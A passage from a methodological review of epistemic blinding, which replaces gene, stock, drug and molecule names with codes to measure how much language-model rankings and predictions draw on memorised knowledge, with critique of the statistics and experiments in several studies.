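If the model relies on what it learned in training, well-known entities should tend to move in a consistent direction when their names appear. A regression can test this. For each entity, the analyst subtracts the average unblinded rank from the average blinded rank, so that a positive shift means the name helped. The model to fit is

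shiftᵢ = a + b × log₁₀(fameᵢ) + c × data scoreᵢ + errorᵢ

Fame could be the number of publications about a gene or news articles about a company. The logarithm keeps a few very famous entities from dominating the result. If b = 3, a gene with 10,000 papers gains six more places from its name than a gene with 100 papers and the same data score. When a model's training text is public, counting mentions in that text gives a more direct measure, as Mozafari and colleagues did for OLMo.

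The data score, such as the result of a fixed formula applied to the table, serves as a control because famous genes often have distinctive data. It also helps account for the fact that a gene that already ranks first without its name can't rise any further. The blinded rank used to calculate the shift is a poor control because any chance error in it also affects the shift. A gene that ranked too low by chance in the blinded runs would then seem to gain from its name. If the analyst has no separate formula, an extra set of blinded runs can supply the control.

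Ordinary standard errors are unreliable here because one gene can rise only if others fall. The analyst can avoid this problem by using the permutation test, shuffling the lists as before and recalculating b each time.

Sorting entities into tiers is a simpler option. Jack and colleagues found that market leaders kept about 80% of their places in the recommendations when the buyer's description changed, while up to 75% of mid-market brands changed. They had too little data to measure the noise floor within each tier, so some of that 75% is ordinary variation between runs.

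A slope near zero doesn't rule out a name effect. A model may have learned good things about one famous company and a scandal about another from its training data, and the two shifts in rank would cancel out.

### Tasks with right answers

When each question has a known answer, the natural measure is accuracy with names minus accuracy without them. The analyst asks the same questions in both conditions and compares the results question by question. This detects smaller differences than comparing two totals, because hard questions are hard in both conditions and so don't affect the comparison.

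Suppose that a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with names and 71 with codes. It gets 12 right only with names and 3 right only with codes, and its result on the other 85 is the same either way. *McNemar's test* uses only the 15 questions where the result changed. If the names made no difference, the model would be equally likely to get each of these right only with names or only with codes. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would then have a probability of about 0.035. A test that treated the two sets of answers as unrelated would give about 0.14.

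Brilli and Georgila, who use McNemar's test in their benchmark audit, ran a set of identical prompts twice and got a score of 81.8% both times. The total was stable, but individual answers could still have changed, with as many becoming right as becoming wrong. Because one bad call to the model could affect every question in that call, they also ran an analysis that resampled whole calls instead of single questions.

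The noise floor has to be on the same scale as the effect. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 tasks that required calling a software function, and reports that harmless rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as repeating the prompt. That ratio is inflated because it compares the spread of differences on single tasks, for rewording, with the spread of averages over all 150 tasks, for repeats, which is bound to be much smaller. The paper's data imply that rewording changed 0.3% to 4.4% of the answers, which for two of the three models is still clearly more than repetition changed.

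If the test finds no difference, the analyst should report the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true effect that the test would probably have caught. For a paired comparison of n questions, of which a share d changes between conditions, it is roughly

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(d/n)

This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 100 questions and d = 0.15, the smallest reliably detectable effect is 11 points, so "no significant difference" would be compatible with a name effect of 5 or even 10 points. Reliably detecting a 5-point effect would take about 470 questions.

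The formula doesn't work when no answers change, because d is then zero. In that case, a rule of thumb is to use 3/n as the upper limit, so if none of 100 answers changes, the true share that would change could still be as high as 3%.

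## The first experiments: cancer drug targets and S&P 500 stocks

Cuccarese tried epistemic blinding on two ranking tasks. Claude chose drug targets for four types of cancer and undervalued stocks from the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. Hiding the names changed an average of 16% of the top 20 picks in the cancer task and 35% in the stock task. Both figures include an unknown amount of ordinary variation between runs.

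### The cancer study

For each cancer, a fixed scoring function ranked about 20,000 human genes, and the top 100 went into a table in shuffled order. Claude then had to rank the best 20 using only the table. Cuccarese ran each prompt once, in a fresh session, for a total of eight runs across the four cancers.

The table gave seven features for each gene:

- the share of tumours with a mutation in the gene
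- whether the gene is significantly mutated, meaning that it has more mutations than chance would explain (yes or no)
- its pLI, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when people tolerate the loss of one copy of the gene poorly
- three "convergence" scores
- its total number of neighbours.

Three AI models trained on biological data (ESM2, Geneformer and ProtT5) each turn a gene or its protein into a list of numbers, and genes with similar lists are neighbours. A gene's convergence score is the number of its neighbours that are significantly mutated in the cancer, divided by the number expected by chance. If 10 are mutated and 2 were expected, the score is 5.

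The results were as follows:

| Cancer | Significantly mutated genes | Strength of signal, according to Cuccarese | Names in both top 20s | Approved targets found, blinded and unblinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukaemia | 30 | Strong | 18 (90%) | 6 of 6 in both |
| Pancreatic cancer | 32 | Concentrated | 16 (80%) | 1 of 1 in both |
| Colorectal cancer (chromosomally unstable type) | 300 | Moderate | 18 (90%) | 1 of 1 in both |
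| Glioblastoma, a brain cancer (IDH-wildtype) | 110 | Weak | 15 (75%) | 3 of 3 in both |

The average overlap was 84%, so names affected at most 13 of the 80 places. Both sets of lists contained all 11 approved targets, the genes or proteins that existing drugs for these cancers act on.

Cuccarese argues that the changes followed a pattern, with well-known genes rising when Claude could see their names and obscure genes with strong features falling. Six genes illustrate this:

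| Gene | Cancer | Blinded rank | Unblinded rank | Change when named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNF43 | Pancreatic | 20 | 6 | Up 14 |
| PTEN | Glioblastoma | 15 | 3 | Up 12 |
| KRAS | Colorectal | 5 | 1 | Up 4 |
| DPP8 | Glioblastoma | 3 | 9 | Down 6 |
| SCN1A | Colorectal | 2 | 11 | Down 9 |
| KCNH7 | Colorectal | 6 | 17 | Down 11 |

All six genes made both top-20 lists, so none of these moves affects the overlap. The two colorectal lists shared 90% of their genes even though SCN1A and KCNH7 fell by about ten places. A laboratory that could test 20 genes would test nearly the same set from either list, but one that could test only five would drop SCN1A.

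These are selected examples, and none comes from the leukaemia lists, although the paper's introduction says the experiment shows "systematic fame bias across four cancer types". Cuccarese gives no average rank shift or Kendall's tau for the cancers, though the released software calculates both. The paper also calls PTEN's shift of 12 places the largest single shift, but RNF43 moved 14.

### What Claude wrote about the genes

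Cuccarese finds the strongest evidence in Claude's justifications. When KRAS appeared as Gene_088, Claude cited a mutation frequency of 42.1%, a high pLI and a convergence score of 22.3, all of which could come from the table. With the name visible, Claude also called it a "druggable oncogene" (an oncogene is a gene that drives cancer when altered) and added the remark about existing drugs.

The name may also have changed how Claude described the data. In the unblinded answer, Claude credited KRAS with "the strongest combined mutation frequency plus structural convergence in this set". In the blinded answer, it ranked four genes above KRAS, and Cuccarese describes these as having higher mutation frequencies and stronger convergence. If the data table shows that any one of them exceeded KRAS on both measures, the unblinded claim was false.

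For glioblastoma, Claude justified ranking PTEN third by calling it "the defining PI3K/AKT pathway tumor suppressor". None of the seven features concerns pathways, so this description too probably came from training. It is accurate, but it is an odd reason to choose a drug target. Most targeted cancer drugs work by blocking a protein, whereas a tumour suppressor restrains growth and is often already lost in tumours, so relying on this fact may have made the ranking worse.

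The paper contains a second version of the KRAS comparison that does not match the first. In this version the mutation frequency is 38%, and both the blinded and the unblinded answer mention a "codon-12 hotspot". The blinded answer adds that "GTPase domain mutations suggest gain-of-function". Codon 12 encodes the protein's twelfth amino acid, and is one of five sites that *Genomic characterization of colorectal tumors* (Harrison, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) used to define KRAS mutations. A GTPase is the type of enzyme that KRAS encodes. None of the seven listed features gives the position of a mutation or the type of protein, and the paper does not explain how either got into a blinded answer.

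The prompt may have contained more data than the paper lists. The mutation frequencies came from a collection of about a million individual mutations, so information on hotspots may have been available. If the prompt included it, the blinding was weak, because a codon-12 hotspot in colorectal cancer identifies KRAS almost as clearly as its name does.

Claude may instead have recognised KRAS from the numbers and recalled what it knew about the gene. *Multi Omics Integration in Colorectal Cancer* reports KRAS mutations in about 40–45% of these cancers. The other genes it lists are well above that (APC at about 80% and TP53 at 50–60%) or well below it (PIK3CA at 15–20% and BRAF at 10–15%), so a frequency of 42.1% is a strong clue that the gene is KRAS. If Claude did recognise it, memory may already have influenced its blinded rank, and the four-place shift could understate the effect of Claude's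 knowledge of KRAS.

The second version might also be a paraphrase or come from another run, since its wording differs from the longer quotations. The saved prompt and answers would show which explanation is right.

### What eight runs can show

Cuccarese never repeated a prompt in the cancer study, so it can't show how much the rankings vary by chance, a limitation the paper acknowledges. When Wu and colleagues repeated identical stock-ranking prompts, the top groups overlapped by 83% to 95%, depending on the model. They did not test Claude, and their task was different, but their result shows that an 84% overlap is not by itself evidence of a name effect. KRAS's rise from fifth to first could also be partly due to chance. The remark about existing drugs is better evidence of a name effect, because the table had no information on drugs, but it does not show how far the name raised KRAS's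 rank.

The blinded lists contained every approved target, so the unblinded lists could not do better. Hiding the names could have caused approved targets to be lost, and none were, but there were only 11. Even if each were an independent test, losing none would be compatible with a true loss rate of almost a quarter. More than half of the targets also come from one cancer.

The choice of candidates also made success easier. The scoring function that supplied the 100 genes in each table had evolved over many rounds, in which Cuccarese judged each version by how highly it ranked approved drug targets in 18 diseases, 15 of them cancers. The paper does not mention holding back any disease for a fair test. Approved targets were therefore likely to stand out in the lists Claude received, whether or not the genes were named.

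The paper also leaves unclear which targets count toward the recovery figures. Doctors treat colorectal cancer with drugs against several targets, but the results list only one. The total may include only targets in the table of 100, in which case the figures leave out any that the scoring function missed.

Cuccarese also concludes that names matter more when the data are ambiguous, but the evidence is four overlaps that do not match the paper's labels for signal strength. Colorectal cancer has a "moderate" signal and the same 90% overlap as leukaemia, whose signal is "strong". Glioblastoma had the weakest signal, but the largest of the six shifts occurred in pancreatic cancer. The paper does not define signal strength numerically, and the highest and lowest overlaps differ by only three names. The conclusion is still plausible, because memory can more easily affect the model's choices when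 no candidate in the table clearly stands out.

The difference between leukaemia and glioblastoma could also be due to the number of serious candidates. If Claude chose only significantly mutated genes, there were 30 candidates for 20 places in leukaemia, so even two random lists would share about 13 names. In glioblastoma there could have been 100 candidates, and two random lists would share four. Corrected for chance, the overlap would then be 0.70 for leukaemia and 0.69 for glioblastoma. Claude may not have chosen this way, but the raw percentages are not enough to rule this out.

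Cuccarese also did not measure fame. The paper calls genes famous or obscure without giving publication counts or any other figure, although the software has an option for fame statistics. One way to measure fame could be to query models directly. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes a score called NameRank, which is the share of 36 language models that can state a specific, correct fact about an entity. The fact must be hard to guess and not follow from the short description in the question.

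General fame may be the wrong measure for this study. SCN1A is one of the supposedly obscure genes, but *SCN1A—Characterization of the Gene’s Variants in the Polish Cohort of Patients* describes it as the most common epilepsy gene. Any up-to-date model's training data probably includes a great deal about it. But SCN1A lacks a reputation in cancer research, so a fair test would need to measure how strongly the literature links each gene to the cancer in question.

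### Whether SCN1A deserved its high blinded rank

SCN1A ranked second in the blinded colorectal list and 11th in the unblinded one. Cuccarese thinks memory lowered the rank of a gene with strong data. But Claude's prior knowledge of SCN1A may have been a good reason to distrust the data.

Cancer researchers have run into this problem before. Lawrence, Stojanov and colleagues (2013), in *Mutational heterogeneity in cancer and the search for new cancer genes*, applied the standard methods of the time to 178 lung tumours and found 450 significantly mutated genes. Almost a quarter encode olfactory receptors, which detect smells. Others encode very large proteins, such as titin in muscle, or proteins of the nervous system. Most of these genes have no obvious way of causing lung cancer.

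The standard tests already allowed for the fact that long genes have more places for harmless mutations. Lawrence and colleagues found that the tests went wrong mainly because they treated mutations as equally likely everywhere in the genome. Mutations are more common in genes that cells rarely use and in DNA that cells copy late before dividing. The rate was about 2.9 times higher in the least active 1% of genes than in the most active 1%, and the gap between the latest-copied and earliest-copied DNA was just as large. Correcting for both factors, and for differences between patients, cut the list from 450 genes to 11.

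Their paper does not discuss *SCN1A*, but the gene has some of the same features. It encodes part of a sodium channel, a pore that nerve cells use to send signals. The Human Protein Atlas, a public database of where genes are active, lists raised *SCN1A* activity in the brain and retina. If colon cells make little use of the gene, mutations could build up there without helping a tumour grow.

Gene length also affects the mutation frequency in the table, which is a plain percentage of tumours. *Analysis of a gene panel for targeted sequencing of colorectal cancer samples* reports SYNE1 mutations in 90 of 273 patients and KRAS mutations in only 76, but warns that SYNE1's total may be purely an artefact of the gene's extreme length. SCN10A, another sodium channel gene, was also among the 25 most frequently mutated genes in that study.

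The remaining features do not provide independent support. SCN1A should have a high pLI for a reason unrelated to cancer. Losing one working copy of the gene causes most cases of Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy, as *Voltage-Gated Sodium Channel Dysfunction in Epilepsy* explains. The convergence scores depend on how many of a gene's neighbours are significantly mutated, and SCN1A's neighbours probably include other channel genes. If the list of mutated genes contains many false positives of this kind, they will also inflate SCN1A's convergence scores. A single error would then make several columns of the table appear to agree. The scores for KCNH7, which encodes a potassium channel, may be inflated in the same way.

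It is unclear whether the colorectal list contains many false positives. Its total of 300 genes is high but not implausible, and the paper does not specify which test produced the list. Harrison and colleagues used the corrected method on 6,111 patients and found 57 significantly mutated genes, but they examined only 199. *Prognostic genome and transcriptome signatures in colorectal cancers* reports 96 driver genes (genes whose mutations help cause the cancer) in 1,063 tumours, and *The genomic landscape of 2,023 colorectal cancers* reports more than 250 putative ones.

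There is also some evidence that sodium channels play a part in colorectal cancer. *Over-expression of Nav1.6 channels is associated with lymph node metastases* examined tissue from 97 patients and lists SCN1A's channel among seven that were highly active in tumours. The analysis counted only patients whose levels were at least twice those in normal tissue, and three of the other channels showed much larger increases. A review, *Ion channel mutations and cancer*, reports variants of sodium channel genes in colorectal cancer. Neither finding shows that mutations in SCN1A help tumours grow, but the gene's association with the brain is not enough reason for a model to dismiss it.

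The demotion could therefore be biologically sound. But the paper does not give Claude's reasons, and Claude may simply have preferred familiar cancer genes. An analyst could check this by recalculating the mutation and convergence columns with the correction from Lawrence and colleagues, then running the blinded prompt again. If SCN1A ranked low without its name, the problem was probably in the original table.

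The case for DPP8 may also be weaker than it looks. Cuccarese describes its convergence signal as the strongest in the glioblastoma table, with scores of 60.9, 30.5 and 16.6 for three groups of neighbours. Since 110 of about 20,000 genes are significantly mutated in that cancer, these scores mean that roughly one in three neighbours in the first group, one in six in the second and one in 11 in the third are significantly mutated. The paper does not give the number of neighbours. If the groups had only three, six and 11, a single mutated gene in each would produce these scores. Such ratios are unreliable when a gene has fewer than about five neighbours, and the language model added a correction for this during the evolution of the scoring function. But the table that Claude ranked gave only the total number of neighbours, so Claude could not have told from it whether one of the three groups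 was tiny.

### The stock study

The stock study asked for the 20 most attractive value investments, meaning companies whose shares look cheap for what the business earns and owns. The table covered about 500 companies and had four kinds of data:

- valuation, such as the share price relative to earnings
- growth in revenue and earnings
- quality, such as profit margins and debt
- dividends.

Claude had to rank using only these data. Cuccarese rescaled all the features by sector and replaced only the ticker symbols, the short codes that identify stocks on an exchange.

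The comparison used five random seeds, numbers that fix how the software shuffles the rows and assigns the codes. The blinded and unblinded lists shared 12 to 14 of their 20 names, averaging 13, and the average Jaccard index was 0.48. The mean rank shift was 3.1 places and ranged from 1.9 to 4.4 across the seeds.

So an average of seven names changed in each list. Cuccarese attributes this to "brand-recognition bias", citing certain stocks that moved the same way in most runs. When Claude could see the tickers, ELV (Elevance Health) and CI (Cigna), both health insurers, rose in four of the five runs, and CTRA (Coterra Energy), an oil and gas producer, fell in three.

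That is weak evidence of a pattern. If a stock were equally likely to rise or fall in the ranking in each run, it would have a 50% chance of falling in at least three of five runs and a 19% chance of rising in at least four. Among 20 such stocks, about four would rise in at least four runs by chance. The actual number expected by chance is lower because some stocks keep their place or drop out of a list, but two examples chosen after seeing the results are not enough to rule out chance.

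They are also poor examples of brand recognition. Elevance has used its current name only since 2022, and the paper does not measure how well known any of the companies are. Claude can also tell from a ticker what a company does, which could affect its judgement of the company's value even if the company is not famous.

The larger change does not show that memory matters more in finance than in biology. Claude had five times as many candidates to choose from, and if many were nearly tied, small random differences between runs could have changed which ones made the top 20.

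Cuccarese could still estimate the noise floor without new runs. The five seeds produced five blinded and five unblinded lists, which allow ten comparisons within each condition. Because the row order differs between seeds, these should be compared with the 20 pairs that combine a blinded list from one seed with an unblinded list from another. If blinded lists from different seeds also shared only about 13 names, and unblinded lists did too, there would be little sign of a name effect, whereas 17 or 18 shared names within each condition would be strong evidence of one.

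### Auditability, not accuracy

Cuccarese aims for auditability rather than accuracy. Auditability here means being able to measure how much of an answer came from the supplied data and how much from training. The analyst decides whether the influence of training is welcome. Only laboratory experiments could show which list contains the better new drug targets, and the paper reports none.

This aim fits SCN1A, where the difference between the two ranks gives an analyst a reason to look for a flaw in the table. But the paper's conclusion makes the stronger claim that names bias the output "away from conclusions supported by the data alone". If the mutation columns are misleading, good data might support a lower rank for SCN1A.

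Cuccarese lists other limits. All the experiments used Claude, and models with different training data may respond to names more or less strongly. The study compared only full blinding with no blinding, so it cannot show the effect of hiding only the most famous names. Some rows also remain recognisable without a name. For example, a smartphone company worth $3 trillion can only be Apple.

Auditability also depends on accurate measurement, which for the cancers requires repeated runs. Running each of the eight prompts five times, for a total of 40 runs, would be enough to estimate a noise floor for each cancer and test whether the names changed the output more than chance did.

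## Choosing what to hide

An analyst who blinds a prompt must decide what to replace each name with and whether to hide anything else. Both choices affect how much information loss and re-identification distort the name effect.

### Codes, invented names and descriptions

For the gene EGFR, the main options look like this:

| Replacement | EGFR becomes | What the model can still infer |
|---|---|---|
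| Numbered code | Gene_05 | That it is a gene |
| Random string | XQ7RT2MPL4 | Almost nothing |
| Invented name | TROVK1 | Whatever the spelling suggests |
| Synonym | ERBB1 | The gene's identity, if the model knows the synonym |
| Functional description | A receptor that makes cells grow | What the gene does, and perhaps which gene it is |

Numbered codes are the best default for tables. Random strings usually aren't worth the trouble, even though they look more neutral. *Knowledgeless Language Models* describes adding 100 random ten-character strings to a model's vocabulary before training, so that each was a single token with no earlier associations. An analyst using a trained model can't do this, so the model will split a random string into familiar fragments. Hiding only part of a name is worse because it leaves a strong clue. Deußer and colleagues included this option in their comparison,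 turning "London" into "Lo\*\*\*\*".

Codes look unnatural in running text and make it obvious that something is missing. Invented names avoid this but take more care to create. The instructions for generating them in *MemoReason* (2026) require names that English speakers can pronounce, and rule out placeholders, slight edits of real names and anything that contradicts the document. *DERELAB* (2026) describes building words from the letter patterns of real ones, then discarding any that are real or unpronounceable.

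Replacing a name with a synonym is a much milder change. *ColdDDI* (2026), a benchmark of interactions between drugs, includes a test that replaces each drug's usual name with up to three synonyms. A large drop in accuracy would mean the model depends on the usual name. But if accuracy stays the same, the model may know the drug by both names, so the test can't show that it relied on the supplied data.

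Describing a gene's function restores some of the meaning lost when a code replaces its name, but a precise description can identify the gene almost as well as the name does. A description is also no use unless the data link it to a code. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* left a question about "the rod opsin gene" out of its tests with hidden gene names because nothing in the coded data showed which gene that was. Analysts who use descriptions should therefore put them in the table next to the codes, and include them in the unblinded prompt too.

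### Names that carry information

Some names describe the thing they refer to. Cuccarese gives the examples of systematic chemical names, which encode a molecule's structure, and drug suffixes. Cuccarese advises hiding identity but not "nomenclature that carries functional meaning". But a name like ampicillin identifies one drug, and its ending also marks the drug as a penicillin-type antibiotic.

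In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much models infer from such endings. They attached real endings to invented stems, producing fake drug names such as "dimicillin", and asked ten models what these were. The options included "non-existent drug" and the drug class that the ending implies. Models chose the implied class more often for these names than for fully invented words such as "dimiglimto". Some models treated "tablecillin" as a real medicine.

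The researchers then estimated how much of a model's response to a real drug name comes from the ending alone:

affix score = (P(invented stem, real ending) − P(both invented)) / (P(real name) − P(both invented))

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to the correct definition. Suppose it is 90% for ampicillin, 70% for dimicillin and 10% for dimiglimto. The score is then (70 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.75, so three quarters of the response comes from "-cillin".

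For Qwen2.5-7B, the name's ending was the main source for 206 of 653 real drugs, and the full name was the main source for 157. For OLMo-3-7B, the counts were 120 and 115. For most of the rest, neither model reliably distinguished the real name from an invented one. Both models are small, and larger ones probably know more about individual drugs.

If an analyst replaces drug names with codes, the name effect will reflect both the model's memory of particular drugs and the information in the names' endings. Adding a drug class column to both the named and coded prompts removes most of the effect of the endings. Chemical names are harder to handle because a column giving the full structure also identifies the molecule.

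### Diseases, dates, labels and units

Cuccarese's protocol hides identifiers and other proper nouns that may have appeared in the model's training data. It keeps column labels, units, numbers, dates and the names of data sources, because the model needs them to interpret the table. Without its label, a value of 58 could be a percentage of tumours or a number of patients.

Disease names fall in between. The model needs "colorectal cancer" to know what the drug has to treat, but the name also helps it identify a hidden gene from a 42% mutation frequency. The released tool lets users choose which columns to hide. An analyst who is unsure could run four prompts, one for each combination of visible or hidden gene names and disease. If hiding the gene names changes the output much more when the disease is visible, the model is probably recalling links between the two.

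Partial blinding is most clearly needed when a study hides several things at once. *GenoMorph* reports that Qwen3, working from text alone, lost 39.66 percentage points of accuracy when codes replaced the names of genes and other molecules. Hiding one type of name at a time would have shown which names mattered.

Names in the instructions can also affect a model's output. In *SeqMaestro* (2026), a language model proposes features of genetic sequences that might explain a measurement. When the task description named the protein involved, PTBP1, 84% of the proposed features cited it. With the name hidden, only 6 of 3,569 features mentioned a protein of that kind, and five of those came after the model had received feedback on earlier features. Hiding the name changed the explanations far more than the accuracy of the predictions, which stayed about the same.

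News text contains even more identifiers. In *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, Jeon and Lee (2026) replaced tickers and the names of companies, products and executives, such as Apple, iPhone and Tim Cook. They kept each company's sector and do not claim to have blocked every leak. Even thorough replacement may not hide a company's identity. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini still identified 66.88% of the firms in earnings calls after software had replaced the names.

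### Six levels of blinding in chemistry

Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, hid the name of the property, the numbers and the molecules themselves in stages. Their models had to predict a property of a molecule from its SMILES string, a line of text that describes its structure. Benzene, for example, is c1ccccc1. They tested a small, a medium and a large version of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 on three public datasets:

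- Delaney: how well 1,128 compounds dissolve in water
- Lipophilicity: how 4,200 compounds divide between water and octanol, an oily alcohol
- QM7: the calculated energy needed to break each of 6,834 small molecules into separate atoms.

Each prompt contained 0, 60 or 1,000 example molecules with their values. The score was the correlation between predicted and true values, where 100% is a perfect linear relationship.

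The blinding had six levels:

| Level | What the prompt calls the property | Values | Structure strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its name, such as "log solubility" | Original | Original |
| 2 | A hint, such as "related to solubility" | Disguised | Original |
| 3 | "Molecular property" | Original | Original |
| 4 | "Molecular property" | Disguised | Original |
| 5 | "Sample property" | Original | Disguised |
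| 6 | "Sample property" | Disguised | Disguised |

To disguise the values, the researchers reversed their order and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100:

new value = 100 × (highest − value) / (highest − lowest)

The most soluble compound therefore scores 0 and the least soluble 100. The relative distances between compounds stay the same, so the task is no harder in principle. To disguise the structures, the researchers consistently replaced each character with another, which turned the string for benzene into araaaaar. The pattern of rings and branches survives, but the string no longer looks like chemistry. At levels 5 and 6, they also removed all chemical terms from the instructions and addressed the model as a "machine learning model" instead of a "professional chemist".

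Some steps change several things at once, so it is hard to attribute a drop to any one of them. The paper is also inconsistent about molecule names. According to the methods section, each molecule is described only by its SMILES string, but the sample prompts for Levels 1 and 2, unlike those for Level 5, also include names such as benzene and toluene. If the real prompts differed in the same way, losing the names could explain some of the drop at Level 5.

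### What the examples and the blinding changed

Without examples or blinding, the largest models reached 85–90% on solubility. Scores on lipophilicity were roughly 30–40%. On QM7, every model scored near zero except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached about 53%.

Adding 60 examples lowered the score in 19 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset, while going from 60 to 1,000 raised it in 21. Busch and colleagues suggest that 60 examples conflict with the model's prior knowledge but are too few to correct it. The change in instructions may also have contributed. The prompt without examples only requested a number, while the prompt with examples included instructions to find similar molecules and average their values. Among only 60 molecules, the nearest ones may not be very similar.

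The blinding comparison used 1,000 examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model overall, had these scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Level | Solubility | Lipophilicity | QM7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% (94–97) | 72% (62–81) | 68% (56–80) |
| 2 | 96% (95–98) | 57% (41–71) | 71% (62–80) |
| 3 | 96% (95–97) | 65% (54–74) | 66% (53–78) |
| 4 | 96% (94–97) | 53% (39–65) | 75% (67–82) |
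| 5 | 93% (90–96) | 42% (29–55) | 65% (54–75) |
| 6 | 93% (90–95) | 35% (22–48) | 71% (63–78) |

The drop on lipophilicity, from 72% to 35%, is well outside the error bars. GPT-5's score fell by about as much, and eight of the nine models scored lower at Level 6 than at Level 1. On solubility, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 96% to 92% (93% in the table of confidence intervals), and the intervals overlap. Scores on QM7 show no clear trend. Hiding only the property's name, by replacing it with "molecular property", made no consistent difference across all models and datasets.

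On solubility, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89% with no examples and about 92% with examples but everything else hidden, so either memory or the supplied examples were almost enough alone. When memory and data lead to the same answer, the name effect will be small however much the model used its memory. The small drop on solubility therefore does not show that the model used its memory little.

A high blinded score doesn't require knowledge of chemistry. A statistical model that only counts the characters in each string scored 89% on solubility, 40% on lipophilicity and 90% on QM7. None of the language models clearly beat it at full blinding.

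Blinding greatly improved the predictions in one case, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on QM7 from 6% at Level 1 to 44% at Level 6, a gain of 38 points (confidence interval 17 to 54). The researchers suggest that hiding the context stopped the model from applying false beliefs about the property. But Level 4, which left the structures visible, already gave a gain of 37 points. The original values are large negative numbers, from about −500 to −2,500, and GPT-5 also did much better on this dataset once the values were rescaled, so part of Flash's gain may come from numbers that are easier to work with.

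Most of the other differences between levels are too small to interpret. The researchers ran each configuration only twice, with 150 test molecules, and the typical confidence interval was 13 points wide for solubility, 30 for lipophilicity and 27 for QM7. Newer models have since replaced all nine models tested, so the individual scores are weak evidence about current systems.

### Testing the disguise on memorised values

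Busch and colleagues also tested whether the disguises work on facts that models certainly know, using the atomic weights of 41 elements and the boiling points of 45 compounds from Wikipedia. Given no examples, the nine models reproduced the first three digits 96% of the time for atomic weights and 42% of the time for boiling points. For the three chemistry datasets the rate was at most 0.33%, about as low as for a 2025 dataset published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models had probably not memorised the three chemistry datasets digit by digit, though they could still remember approximate values.

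The researchers then blinded the memorised values. To detect recall, they took the answers whose first digit was correct and checked how often the second digit was also correct. If a model's answers reflect only the rough size of a number, the second digit should be right about 10% of the time.

| Level | Boiling points | Atomic weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 100% |
| 2 | 52% | 77% |
| 3 | 83% | 100% |
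| 4 | 27% | 31% |
| 5 | 18% | – |
| 6 | 13% | – |

Hiding the property's name (Level 3) had almost no effect, because the models could recognise boiling points from the examples. Disguising the values worked on weaker models, but stronger ones could recall the true value and work out the conversion from the examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash still got the second digit right 56% of the time at Level 4. Newer models may be even better at undoing such disguises.

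Recall fell to about chance only when the structures were disguised too. At Level 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored above chance, and at Level 6 no model clearly did. With just 45 compounds, the test can't rule out a small amount of remaining recall. The atomic weights had no Level 5 or 6 because each element appears only once, so a model could not learn from the examples what a disguised symbol means.

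The figures for Levels 2, 4 and 6 may also somewhat understate recall. At those levels a model has to remember the value and convert it precisely, and a failed conversion looks the same as a failure to remember. Level 5 avoids this problem by using the original values. The share of boiling points with three correct digits was 0.4% at Level 5, compared with 61% at Level 1.

Because models can undo a simple rescaling, Busch and colleagues tried a disguise that is much harder to reverse. They first rescaled each solubility to a number u between 0 and 1, then converted it with a wave that rises and falls twice:

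new value = 50 × (sin(4πu) + 1)

Very different solubilities can now have the same new value, so the true solubility has a correlation of only about 19% with the target, and remembering it hardly helps. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 63–75% with 1,000 examples, while a standard method that averages the most similar molecules scored 49%. This is good evidence that the models learned from the supplied examples.

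### Hiding tickers and dates separately

Dates matter most when a task covers events from before the knowledge cutoff. A model that sees a date in March 2020 may remember that share prices crashed, even if it can't tell which companies it is looking at. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, a benchmark released in May 2026, therefore separate the two kinds of memory. Their AI agents trade shares in the CSI300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, under four conditions:

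| Condition | Ticker | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Real | Real |
| Stock-blind | Alias, such as asset_0006 | Real |
| Date-blind | Real | Day number |
| Blinded | Alias | Day number |

The agents have six tools for tasks such as screening stocks and looking up price histories, and any of these tools could reveal a real name. A program between the agent and the database prevents this. When the agent asks about asset_0006, the program translates the alias into the real ticker and runs the query. It then replaces the tickers and dates in the result before the agent sees it. The returns and other figures come from the original prices, so they are the same in every condition.

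Each stock keeps the same alias, such as asset_0006, throughout a trading run so the agent can follow it from day to day. New runs use new aliases, so nothing learned about an alias carries over. The agent can still see which board, or section of the stock market, a share trades on, because the daily price limits depend on it. The board is a small clue to the stock's identity, but when Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to name the hidden stocks, none got more than 3% right on the first guess.

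The effect was clearest when the agent received no market data, only a list of stocks and its account details. The model Step-3.5-Flash traded when given real tickers, with a median return of −0.16%, but kept its money in cash when given aliases and day numbers, so the identifiers alone had been enough to make it trade.

When the agent had data, hiding the identifiers barely changed its returns. The median return went from −2.11% to −1.83% with the tools, and from −3.61% to −3.76% with a fixed table of candidates. But two very different portfolios can earn the same return, so this is weak evidence that the names had no effect. Comparing which stocks the agent bought would be a more direct test.

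Three other models, GPT-5.5, Doubao Seed 2.0 and Claude Opus 4.7, each earned 1.0 to 1.3 points less when blinded. They may have profited from what they remembered about these companies or dates, but the researchers ran only three seeds and give no error bars for these figures. Claude's behaviour changed much more than its returns. Its annual turnover (how much of the portfolio it trades) rose from 21 to 73 times the portfolio's value, and the share of days it placed no orders fell from 20% to 2%.

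The paper gives no returns for the stock-blind and date-blind conditions, only three sample explanations for each from Step-3.5-Flash. In the date-blind samples, which kept real tickers, the model still mentioned a company's "rare-earth sector", which was not in the data. In the stock-blind samples, which used aliases but kept real dates, it no longer named industries, but it called one stock's valuation "reasonable" without any valuation data. In the fully blinded samples, it cited only figures such as returns, volatility and losses.

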